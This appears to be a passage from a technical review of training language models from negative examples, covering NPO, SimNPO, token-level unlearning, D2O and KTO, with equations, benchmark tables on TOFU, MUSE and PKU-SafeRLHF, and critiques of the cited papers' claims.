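The result for NPO also requires a step size of at most one. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, each example's logit moves almost independently. Gradient ascent moves it by a roughly constant amount per step. Under NPO, once the logit has moved a distance $u$, the next step is proportional to $e^{-\beta u}$, so the distance grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

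The theorem covers only the speed of drift on the forget set, not what happens to retained knowledge. Near-orthogonality also removes the main danger in a language model, which is that forgetting one text changes the predictions for many similar ones.

The optimizer also matters. The TOFU experiments used AdamW, which scales each step by the size of recent gradients and so largely cancels a uniform change in the size of the loss. Zhang and colleagues mention this when discussing how to weight their loss terms. So in a language model, NPO's weight probably matters most as a relative weight, because it makes examples the model has already forgotten count for less than the remaining examples and the retain loss.

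In a small classification experiment, gradient ascent was less stable than NPO. Its predictions on the retained data diverged within 2,000 steps, with or without a retain loss, even though its learning rate was a tenth of NPO's. With a retain loss, NPO's predictions drifted slowly and then leveled off.

### Results on TOFU

On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues compared NPO to gradient ascent and to methods that teach the model to answer "I don't know". They tested NPO alone, with a retain loss, and with a KL penalty on the retain set. They trained for ten epochs, averaged the results over five random seeds, and compared each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest.

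| Share forgotten | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% | All three NPO versions had near-perfect forget quality; some older methods also passed 0.05 |
| 5% | Only the NPO versions passed 0.05 |
| 10% | Only NPO with a retain loss passed 0.05 while preserving most of the utility |
| 20% and 30% | Only NPO with a retain loss passed 0.05 |
| 50% | NPO with a retain loss reached about 0.001, and passed 0.05 after the researchers gave the retain loss five times the weight |
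| 90% | NPO passed 0.05 with the retain loss weighted twelve times |

Utility stayed above 0.55 in the tuned runs at 50 and 90 percent. For every task beyond 10 percent, the researchers measured forget quality only on questions about the standard set of 20 authors. NPO's forget quality reached a plateau, whereas gradient ascent's peaked only briefly. NPO with a retain loss produced fluent, wrong answers about the forgotten authors in much the same format as before, while the "I don't know" methods also produced claims of ignorance about common knowledge.

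These results show that the bare loss does far less damage than gradient ascent. They partly settle the disagreement over that loss, which Duan and colleagues had expected to ruin the model. But all the successes at 20 percent and above came from runs that also trained on the retained authors, so they don't show that negative examples alone are enough.

The overall utility score also misses some of the damage. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the 10-author test, and NPO with a retain loss lowered utility only from 0.62 to 0.57. But the model became much worse at reproducing the correct answers about the retained authors, which it was still training on. The length-adjusted probability of those answers fell from 0.99 to 0.51, and word overlap with them fell from 0.98 to 0.47.

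Even the forgetting results vary between research groups. Fan and colleagues, three of whom had helped develop NPO, measured a forget quality of 0.79 for NPO on TOFU's 10-author task. Wang and colleagues measured less than 0.001 on the 10-author and 20-author tasks, with both Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. They trained for five epochs, set $\beta$ to 0.5 and used a KL penalty in place of the retain loss. NPO's success on TOFU evidently depends on such choices.

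### SimNPO and the reference model

NPO's weight depends on how far a response has fallen from its original probability, which is a poor measure of how likely it is now. A weakly memorized response therefore gets the same initial weight as a strongly memorized one. Fan and colleagues call this problem reference-model bias. In their test, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 for the longer half of the answers, 0.58 for the shorter half, and close to zero for the most strongly memorized answers.

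The weight also doesn't adjust for length, because it depends on the probability of the whole answer. NPO gives the same weight to a 100-token answer and a 10-token answer if both have a log-ratio of −50, even though the average token has kept 61 percent of its original probability in the long answer and only 0.7 percent in the short one.

Fan and colleagues also object that the weight offers no protection at the start of training. The policy is then identical to the reference model, so NPO begins as gradient ascent, and they found that much of the drop in utility came in the early epochs.

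Their alternative, SimNPO, has no reference model and divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is normally zero. If $q$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, the weight on the gradient ascent update becomes

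$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^\beta}{1+q^\beta}$$

The push now fades when the tokens become improbable in absolute terms, but this doesn't solve the problem of the early epochs. A model trained on TOFU starts with $q$ near 0.99 on the forget set, so the second fraction starts near one, as NPO's weight does. The initial difference between the two weights is the division by length. Fan and colleagues' experiments support this reading, since dividing by length also improved gradient ascent with a retain loss.

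The next table compares the methods on the 10-author TOFU task and on MUSE, a benchmark for removing news articles and Harry Potter books. The MUSE rows show how well the model answers questions about the removed or retained material. NPO and SimNPO include a retain loss, but gradient ascent does not.

| Measure | Original | Retrained | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
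| TOFU: utility | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU: probability of retained answers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| News: removed articles | 62.9 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| News: retained articles | 54.3 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| Books: retained material | 67.0 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 48.3 |

On the books, SimNPO preserved twice as much of the knowledge the model was meant to keep as NPO did, but its utility on TOFU was only slightly higher. On the news articles, NPO reduced the score for word-for-word recitation from 58.3 to 2.5, but the model still answered questions about the articles almost as well as before. Similarly, in the earlier TOFU example, a model gave the fact it was supposed to have forgotten in different words.

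SimNPO can also make a model collapse. *CALIBURN* (2026) applied it to Zephyr-7B to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. After one epoch with $\beta = 1$, the model scored 34.2 percent on cybersecurity and 54.3 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. After a second epoch, it scored 25.5 and 28.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent on either test. A model trained with NPO for three epochs at the same learning rate still scored 55.3 percent on MMLU, but it kept more of the hazardous knowledge, scoring 36.9 percent on cybersecurity.

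The loss has a lower bound in both cases, so the bound itself can't be what protects a model. How quickly the gradient's weight shrinks matters more. With $\beta = 1$, the second fraction in SimNPO's weight is still 0.18 when the average token's probability has fallen to 0.1, compared with about 0.0002 for $\beta = 4$. The slow decrease may have contributed to the collapse, though *CALIBURN* doesn't isolate the cause.

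### Penalizing only some of the words

Unlearning has the same token-level credit problem as dialogue training, since an answer that reveals where someone was born may contain only one or two private words. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) blame much of NPO's damage on penalizing all the words alike. In their test on the 10-author task, NPO lowered utility from 0.76 to 0.11, a much larger drop than Fan and colleagues found. The starting scores differ, however, so the two groups did not measure utility in quite the same way.

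Zhou and colleagues used two methods to separate the unwanted words from the general ones. They asked ChatGPT-4, and they also hid each word in turn and counted it as general if DistilBERT, a small language model, could guess it from the rest. When they applied NPO only to the unwanted words, utility still fell by 74 percent. The general words had lost probability even though the loss didn't penalize them directly.

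They therefore made two further changes. They added a likelihood term on the general words, and they penalized the logits of the unwanted words in place of their probabilities. For one unwanted token with logit $z$, the penalty is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\left(\beta\,(z_{\text{ref}} - z_\theta)\right)$$

The second change addresses the squeezing effect directly, because the logit penalty moves only the bad token's logit. In the four-token example, penalizing D this way would raise the probabilities of A, B and C while keeping their proportions the same. In a full network, the penalty can still affect other positions through shared parameters. The complete method kept most of the model's utility and forgot roughly as well as NPO, but it doesn't learn from negative examples alone, because it uses the harmless words in each forgotten answer as positive examples.

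Wang and colleagues weight each token by its own probability, so they don't need to label words. Their weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's log-probability by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If the trainer treats the weight as a constant during each update, $\alpha = 1$ cancels the factor $1/p$ in the gradient and gives the direct penalty, applied token by token. They used $\alpha$ values of 5 and 7, which make the gradient shrink much faster as $p$ falls. Their second method, TNPO, calculates NPO's weight separately for each token, so that one very unlikely word doesn't switch off the penalty for a whole answer.

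They compared the methods by extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the beginning. These are the results for the 10-author task on Llama-2-7B, with a KL penalty added to every method.

| Method | Forgotten authors | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| TNPO | 0.02 | 0.50 |
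| WGA | 0.01 | 0.47 |

By this measure, both token-level methods forgot more than NPO and preserved more than twice as much retained knowledge. But on forget quality, TNPO scored exactly the same as before unlearning, while NPO scored better, though still below 0.001. Extraction strength improves as the model loses more of the answer, while forget quality improves only as the model comes to resemble the retrained one. Wang and colleagues prefer their own methods because they preserve more retained knowledge, but they acknowledge that the measures conflict and say that all the objectives still need regularization.

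Other researchers have moved further from gradient ascent. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) replaced it with an inverted hinge loss and largely preserved the model's utility on TOFU. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) trained a helper model to remember the forget set, then subtracted its logits from the original model's. This method reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author task. On the larger tasks, the baselines gave mostly nonsensical answers about forgotten authors.

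### NPO in recent benchmarks

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language model unlearning. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic comparison on TOFU in *OpenUnlearning*, testing eight methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 27 tuning trials each. The overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. RMU, in the table below, disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set.

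| Method | Utility | Privacy | Forgetting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

NPO's low rank is due entirely to its privacy score. That score comes from membership inference attacks, which use a model's confidence in a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. If a model assigns a text a much lower probability than a model retrained without it would, the low probability reveals that the text was once in the training data. NPO pushed probabilities below the retrained model's level, as one might expect from a loss with no stopping point. Dorna and colleagues conclude that a good method must detect when the model has returned to its default behavior and stop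 there.

They also give reasons not to rely too much on the ranking. Other ways of combining the scores produced very different orders. In their separate study of the metrics, membership inference was good at distinguishing models that had seen the data from models that had not, but its results often changed after the researchers compressed a model or briefly retrained it. Extraction strength was the most reliable metric overall. Gradient ascent still reached a utility of 0.79, so tuning and a retain loss can prevent a complete collapse.

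Papers from 2026 mainly use NPO and SimNPO as baselines and starting points. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) compares its method with both, always with retain regularization. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) adds a calibration step to each, and *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) got its best results on MUSE by adding a contrastive term to SimNPO.

NPO now trails newer methods on several tasks. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) tested the removal of individual facts using datasets from model editing. On one dataset, the model still scored 17.0 on the facts to be forgotten after NPO, compared with 0.4 after the new method, but NPO did slightly less harm to unrelated facts. The gaps on two other datasets were smaller. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested models that handle both images and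 text. Gradient ascent forgot well but greatly reduced the models' utility. NPO was more stable but less effective than removing selected neurons, and it forgot more on questions with an image than on text-only questions.

An experiment with AI agents shows that the retained data have to cover the same tasks as the data being forgotten. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) used NPO to make agents forget particular sequences of actions. When the retain set contained examples from other tasks, the agents' success rate on the affected tasks fell from 91.5 to 1.2 percent. The success rate was 87.9 percent when the retain set instead contained examples of other ways to complete the affected tasks.

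## Can a model's own samples replace the missing good examples?

Unlearning researchers usually have retained data to train on alongside the text they want to remove. A developer with a collection of harmful responses may have no comparable data, because nobody has written a safe answer to each prompt. A model that follows instructions can write these answers itself. CRINGE used single tokens from the model in place of human-written good examples, and distributional dispreference optimization (D2O) uses whole responses. Duan and colleagues designed D2O to raise the probability of several model-generated responses while lowering the probability of one that a person labeled harmful.

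### How D2O works

For each prompt $x$ with a bad response $y_l$, the model generates $K$ responses, $y_1$ to $y_K$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta \bar s - \alpha \ell)\right]$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average log-ratio of the $K$ samples and $\ell$ is the log-ratio of the bad response. D2O's loss is DPO's with $\bar s$ in place of the preferred response's log-ratio. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training pulls the policy toward the samples, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it pushes the policy away from the bad response. DPO uses one constant for both. D2O also allows separate reference models for the samples and the bad response. The reference for the samples, $\pi_{r^-}$, should be relatively harmful, such as the original model, and the reference for the bad response, $\pi_{r^+}$, should be safer, such as the policy from the previous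 epoch. In the main experiments both were the original model, which avoided loading a third model.

The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\alpha \ell - \beta \bar s)\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \alpha \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Before the first update, every log-ratio is zero, so the sigmoid factor is one half. With $K = 11$ and both constants at 0.1, each sample gets one eleventh of the weight of the bad response, so a harmful response among the samples does limited damage. The sigmoid factor shrinks as the gap between the samples' average log-ratio and that of the bad response widens, falling to about 0.007 when the samples' average is 50 higher.

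The original model generated most of the samples before training began. Duan and colleagues wrote 11 moral instructions and placed them before the prompts. One instruction was to avoid dangerous, illegal or biased content, another was to give answers suitable for children, and another was to use the tone of a caring friend or therapist. The model produced 154,176 responses to the 14,016 training prompts. The researchers then removed the instructions for training and testing, so the model learned to answer a prompt alone as it had answered it with an instruction.

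A short calculation shows what the instructions contribute. Let $m$ be the distribution of the instructed responses. With many samples and the original model as reference, the average log-ratio approaches

$$\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy, so raising the average pulls the policy toward the instructed behavior. Without instructions, $m$ is the original model, and the expression reduces to minus the forward KL. This is already at its maximum before training, so on average the first update is the same as it would be without the samples. In later updates, uninstructed samples only keep the policy close to the original model.

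### Checking the theory

Duan and colleagues present D2O as learning a preference between distributions of responses. DPO assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is the sigmoid of the first response's reward minus the second's. D2O defines a distribution's reward as the average reward of its responses, and models a preference for the policy over the distribution of bad responses.

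They also claim that this preference probability is an upper bound on the one DPO uses for individual pairs when $\alpha = \beta$. If $d$ is the margin for one pair, meaning $\beta$ times the sample's log-ratio minus that of the bad response, the claim is

$$\sigma(\mathbb{E}[d]) \geq \mathbb{E}[\sigma(d)]$$

Jensen's inequality guarantees this for a concave function, but the sigmoid is concave only where the margin is positive. With margins of −4 and 0, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.26, so the claimed bound fails. Negative margins are likely early in training, because every margin starts at zero and can move either way.

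The logarithm of the sigmoid is concave everywhere, so a corrected version always holds:

$$\log \sigma(\mathbb{E}[d]) \geq \mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(d)]$$

In the example, the two sides are −2.13 and −2.36. Training minimizes the negative of these quantities, so D2O's loss is never higher than the average DPO loss over the same pairs. D2O's loss can be low when the samples score higher than the bad response on average, even if some of them don't, so a lower loss doesn't make the resulting model better.

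DPO and D2O weight the samples differently. With margins of −4 and 0, DPO gives the samples weights of 0.98 and 0.50, so it pushes harder on the one with the lower margin. D2O gives both a weight of 0.88. This difference is a better argument for averaging than the bound is, since DPO's extra push works against the training if a sample's margin is low because it is harmful and resembles the bad response.

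The remaining claim is that D2O implicitly penalizes the Jeffrey divergence from the reference model, which is the sum of forward and reverse KL. The proof combines a reverse-KL penalty, used for the policy's responses, with a forward-KL penalty, used for the bad ones, and treats both as leading to a reward in the form of a log-ratio. Reverse KL does lead to one. But if a policy $\pi^*$ maximizes the expected reward $r$ minus $\alpha$ times the forward KL, calculus gives

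$$r(y) = c - \alpha\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

where $c$ is a constant. This contains a plain ratio, so the log-ratio in D2O's loss does not follow from it.

The reverse-KL part has the wrong sign as well. If the samples came from the current policy, their average log-ratio would equal the reverse KL. D2O's loss falls as that average rises, whereas a reverse-KL penalty would rise with it. The pull toward the distribution that produced the samples is what restrains the model. Duan and colleagues also stated in a preprint that D2O's loss converges to the loss computed with real positive examples, but the published theorem omits this.

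### Results on harmful prompts

The main experiment used Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model built on LLaMA, and one randomly chosen pair of answers for each training prompt in PKU-SafeRLHF. Duan and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,582 other prompts from the same dataset. One reward model scored harmfulness (lower is better) and another scored helpfulness (higher is better), both on arbitrary scales. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the original Alpaca, and MMLU measured general knowledge.

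| Training | Good examples | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | GPT-4 wins | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | – | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.61 |
| Gradient ascent | Truthful answers to other questions | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.13% | 38.63 |
| Imitation only | Human-preferred responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.08% | 33.20 |
| Imitation only | Instructed samples | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.71% | 27.03 |
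| DPO, one pair per prompt | Human-preferred responses | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43% | 38.61 |
| DPO, full dataset | Human-preferred responses | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.20% | 37.76 |
| D2O | Instructed samples | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82% | 38.66 |

D2O produced the least harmful answers and won the most comparisons, even though it used only 14,016 labeled negatives and DPO on the full dataset used 297,394 labeled pairs. The D2O model's MMLU score stayed level with the original model's. When a user asked how to steal drinks, the model trained with full-data DPO suggested a bigger cup, while the D2O model advised against stealing.

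But helpfulness fell from −11.86 to −13.17, slightly less than it did under either version of DPO with human-preferred responses. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this drop is not negligible. The test prompts came from a safety dataset, so the score doesn't measure how much the model's answers to ordinary requests changed.

GPT-4 could declare ties, so a model with a win rate below 50 percent may still have won more comparisons than it lost. One version of D2O won only 21.81 percent of its comparisons, but GPT-4 rated 80.22 percent of its answers at least as good as Alpaca's. It tied about 58 percent of the comparisons and lost about 20 percent.

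For the human evaluation, Alpaca, full-data DPO and D2O each answered 200 test prompts, and two college students rated the 600 answers without knowing which model had written them. The students rated D2O the most harmless and about as helpful as full-data DPO. They agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement), but Duan and colleagues caution that two students with similar backgrounds are a narrow panel.

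A more serious weakness of the automatic scores is that both reward models were trained on labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that also supplied the bad examples and the test prompts. A policy could therefore improve its scores by avoiding what that dataset's annotators disliked. This overlap makes the size of the improvement uncertain, though it doesn't obviously explain D2O's lead over full-data DPO, which had the same advantage.

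D2O's lead was less clear under other judges. One general reward model ranked it first. Another, ArmoRM, scored it at 2.24, just below full-data DPO at 2.25 and a version of DPO that used GPT-3.5's rankings of Alpaca's responses at 2.28. GPT-4 preferred D2O by a wide margin, but it had instructions to prioritize harmlessness.

The results also depended on the starting model. On Qwen2-1.5B, D2O lowered harmfulness from 5.61 to −3.81, while DPO lowered it only to 4.30. Phi-3-mini, which had already gone through safety-oriented preference training, improved only from −14.93 to −15.13. Training it just to imitate the instructed samples worked slightly better, reaching −15.50.

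### What does the work?

Duan and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | GPT-4 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82% |
| No new samples during training | −4.21 | −13.12 | 61.80% |
| Sigmoid applied to each sample separately | −3.39 | −13.39 | 58.72% |
| Ordinary DPO on the same data | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40% |
| No samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.32% |
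| Samples generated without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.81% |
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |

Without the moral instructions, D2O lost nearly all its benefit and reduced harmfulness less than training with no samples. The KL calculation explains why, since uninstructed samples pull the policy back toward the original Alpaca, which often gives harmful answers to harmful prompts.

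The bad examples contributed too. Compared with the original model, harmfulness fell by 2.80 points when the model only imitated instructed samples, by 2.27 when it trained only on the bad responses, and by 5.63 under D2O. The two contributions appear similar in size, but the imitation run used a learning rate a hundred times higher and three epochs instead of one. The high learning rate may also explain that run's large drop on MMLU. The ablations don't include a run that keeps D2O's settings and removes the bad responses, which would be a cleaner test.

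Generating fresh samples during D2O training made almost no difference. At the reported batch size, one epoch lasts only about 440 updates, and new sampling began after 200 updates and was repeated at increasingly long intervals, so the experiment is a weak test of on-policy sampling. Nearly all of D2O's success came from responses that Alpaca had written before training.

The benefit of averaging inside the sigmoid is also uncertain. Applying the sigmoid to each sample separately gives essentially the DPO loss on the same data, yet that run and the DPO run differ by about six percentage points in win rate. Some of D2O's lead over DPO may therefore come from other settings, such as the number of epochs. The reward scores for the separate-sigmoid run are also identical to those in another table for a run that updated both reference models, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

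Updating only $\pi_{r^+}$ during training, with a moving average of the policy, improved helpfulness to −12.43 but raised harmfulness to −3.90. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 brought harmfulness much lower, to −6.22, but helpfulness fell to −13.44 and the score from the first general reward model fell from −1.37 to −1.54. With a single sample per prompt, D2O was less harmful than DPO trained on one pair per prompt, but much less helpful. Performance improved with more samples and peaked at nine.

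### Which labels mattered more?

Duan and colleagues conclude that human negative labels matter more than human positive ones, but the two runs they cite as evidence differ in their good examples as well as their bad ones. DPO with instructed samples and human negatives reached a harmfulness of −2.97, and its good examples were 11 instructed responses for each prompt. DPO with responses ranked by GPT-3.5 reached only −0.73, and its good example for each prompt was one response that Alpaca wrote without moral instructions.

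A cleaner comparison keeps the human negatives fixed. Replacing the human-preferred responses with instructed samples lowered harmfulness under DPO from −1.02 to −2.97 and raised the win rate from 32 to 52 percent. This supports the complaint that the human-preferred responses were poor. It also shows that the choice of good examples matters a lot, even in a method meant to rely on bad ones.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. When the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is one, the best policy under DPO is exactly the distribution of the chosen responses. The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that the choice of rejected responses often matters less. D2O's bad responses came from a dataset instead of the reference model, so the exact result does not apply, but the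 paper's broader conclusion fits the large effect of the moral instructions.

D2O therefore uses only negative human labels, but it also depends on positive information. People wrote the moral instructions, and Alpaca could follow them because it had already trained on good answers. Duan and colleagues list the method's dependence on these instructions as a limitation, and note that a 7-billion-parameter model's abilities limit the quality of its samples. Using a larger model to write the samples could help, but they regard that as distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

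Later descriptions of D2O often leave out the model's own samples. Cheng cites it as a method that trains effectively using only dispreferred samples. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists a method called "Negatives (NN)", apparently D2O, and describes it as discarding positive responses and maximizing the divergence from less preferred ones, which fits the ablation without the model's own samples better than it fits D2O.

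The samples reduce the human labeling D2O needs, but they also increase the computation per prompt. For each prompt, the model generates 11 responses of up to 512 tokens, and each update then processes 12 responses per prompt instead of DPO's two. Training took about an hour and a half on eight A100 processors, compared with four hours for full-data DPO, which had many more prompts.

### Two verdicts on the same loss

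Without its samples, D2O has the same loss as NPO, apart from a constant factor. Zhang and colleagues mention D2O as a concurrent method with a similar formulation. They found the loss effective without samples, but Duan and colleagues reported that it notably hurt every metric.

The verdicts differ mainly because each group compared the loss with a different method. Zhang and colleagues compared it with gradient ascent, which quickly destroyed the model, while Duan and colleagues compared it with D2O, which also had 11 instructed responses for every prompt. Duan and colleagues' results are consistent with both verdicts. The bare loss reached a harmfulness of −0.91 and a win rate of 34 percent, well behind D2O but ahead of gradient ascent, which reached 1.21 and 20 percent. It performed about as well as DPO with one human-preferred response per prompt, which scored −1.02 and 32 percent.

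These scores are hard to reconcile with the catastrophic collapse that Duan and colleagues had predicted. The bare loss made Alpaca less harmful and improved its general reward score from −2.77 to −2.03, though helpfulness fell to −13.49. They didn't report MMLU for this run. Gradient ascent didn't cause a collapse either, since MMLU and helpfulness both stayed close to the original model's. But that run wasn't pure gradient ascent, because it included a balancing update on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with truthful answers. Its main problem was that it barely changed the model.

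The tasks also have different standards for success. Many wrong answers are acceptable on TOFU, but a response to a harmful request must be safe and preferably useful. If the penalty moves probability to the next most likely response, that response may be just as harmful.

Later work on unlearning partly supports the favorable verdict. A gradient analysis of unlearning losses by Wang and colleagues found that NPO causes weaker forgetting than gradient ascent but does less damage to the rest of the model. In a separate study of negative learning, Wang and colleagues probed checkpoints from NPO training and found evidence that it moves a model toward a stable target, which the loss does not specify and which is not necessarily desirable.

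*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses the same problem as D2O. It notes that earlier unlearning methods gave positive feedback only on retained examples and only negative feedback on the questions to be forgotten. When that negative feedback spreads too widely, the model may produce nonsense. A retain loss can protect other knowledge, but it doesn't show the model how to answer the questions it is supposed to forget.

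### Better samples, more helpful answers

Duan and colleagues also tested whether higher-quality good examples would improve D2O. They had Phi-3-mini correct its own responses and used GPT-4o to check their quality. Adding the resulting examples lowered harmfulness only slightly, from −15.13 to −15.35, but raised helpfulness from −2.16 to 0.78. Scores from both general reward models also rose. The experiment used self-correction and an outside judge together, so it can't separate their effects. The judge also takes the method further from relying on negative labels alone.

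The pattern matches the explanation that bad examples show what to remove, while good ones give more guidance about what people want. It also suggests that when the model is already fairly safe, more effort on the samples may improve its answers without making it more harmful.

In October 2024, months after the first version of D2O appeared, Abdolmaleki and colleagues wrote that existing methods were still not good at learning stably from negative feedback alone. D2O is consistent with that assessment, because its stable training also used generated good answers.

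## Can KTO learn from undesirable labels alone?

D2O has to generate good responses to compare with each bad one, but KTO gives each desirable or undesirable response its own loss term. The KTO loss can therefore still be computed without any desirable examples. It's less clear whether training this way still improves the model, because the main KTO experiments kept at least a few desirable examples.

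### The undesirable half of the loss

The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In KTO the outcome is a response's log-ratio, written $\ell$ here, and the reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the reverse KL divergence. The losses for a desirable and an undesirable response are

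$$\mathcal{L}_D = \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_U = \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let the trainer compensate for having more examples of one kind. The gradient of the undesirable half is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_U = \lambda_U\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\left[1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\right]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

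The sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so KTO's push on a bad response is strongest when the response's log-ratio equals $z_0$ and fades as the log-ratio moves away in either direction. NPO's push fades only as the response becomes less likely. The table compares the two for $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 0$, with both weights scaled to start at one.

| Log-ratio of the bad response | NPO weight | KTO weight |
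|---|---|---|
| +50 | 1.99 | 0.027 |
| +10 | 1.46 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| −50 | 0.013 | 0.027 |

NPO and KTO have much the same effect on suppressed responses. They differ on bad responses that have become more likely than they were under the reference model, which can easily happen in negative-only training. In the TOFU experiment described earlier, penalizing one sentence moved probability to its paraphrases. If the dataset also labels those paraphrases as bad, NPO pushes harder against them as their probability rises, while KTO pushes less.

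Ethayarajh and colleagues see this fading as an advantage because human feedback is noisy, and an example that is very hard to fit may be mislabeled and better ignored. They acknowledge that KTO may also ignore hard but necessary examples, and suggest countering this with a lower $\beta$ and more epochs.

### The reference point without good examples

Computing the exact KL divergence would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs:

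$$\hat z_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i+1} \mid x_i)}\right)$$

The last prompt gets the first response. If all the labels are undesirable, every response in this average is bad. Training makes these responses less likely, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the policy may lower their probability whatever prompt comes before them. The average then becomes negative and the estimate is zero. In negative-only training, $\hat z_0$ will therefore probably stay near zero, even if the policy has drifted far from the reference model. A collapsed model that repeats one word would have a large KL divergence, but this estimate could still be zero.

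Even an accurate estimate of $z_0$ would do little to keep the policy near the reference model. KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant during each update, so it never pulls the policy back. A higher $z_0$ only makes the push against undesirable responses fade earlier. With $\beta = 0.1$, a $z_0$ of 20 would reduce the push on a response with a log-ratio of zero to 42 percent of its maximum.

The reference point $z_0$ is also meant to make learning more precise. If the model crudely raises the probability of a good response, the KL divergence rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what makes that response good. For the same check to work on a bad response, $z_0$ would have to fall along with the response's log-ratio, but it cannot go below zero. A policy that crudely suppresses many responses can therefore reduce the loss as much as one that suppresses only the bad behavior.

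Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it reasonable to skip estimating the divergence and set it to zero when the reference model has already had ordinary fine-tuning on the desirable responses. In that case, they expect the policy to scatter the probability it takes from undesirable responses, which leaves little divergence. Without that fine-tuning, they consider the estimate necessary.

A small divergence is plausible, since removing outputs with total probability $q$ and rescaling the rest gives a reverse KL of only $-\log(1-q)$. For token D in the four-token example, that is about 0.05. But Ethayarajh and colleagues did not measure where the probability went, and the squeezing effect suggests that it often concentrates on the most likely output instead of spreading out. Their explanation also relies on fine-tuning with good responses, which negative-only data lacks.

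### Fixing the reference point at zero

With $z_0$ fixed at zero, the undesirable half becomes $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta\ell)$. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this and other changes to the loss by training a chat model, Zephyr-β-SFT, on both desirable and undesirable responses. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Version | Loss on a bad response, up to a constant factor | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
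|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | – | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Standard KTO | $\sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))$ | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point fixed at zero | $\sigma(\beta\ell)$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
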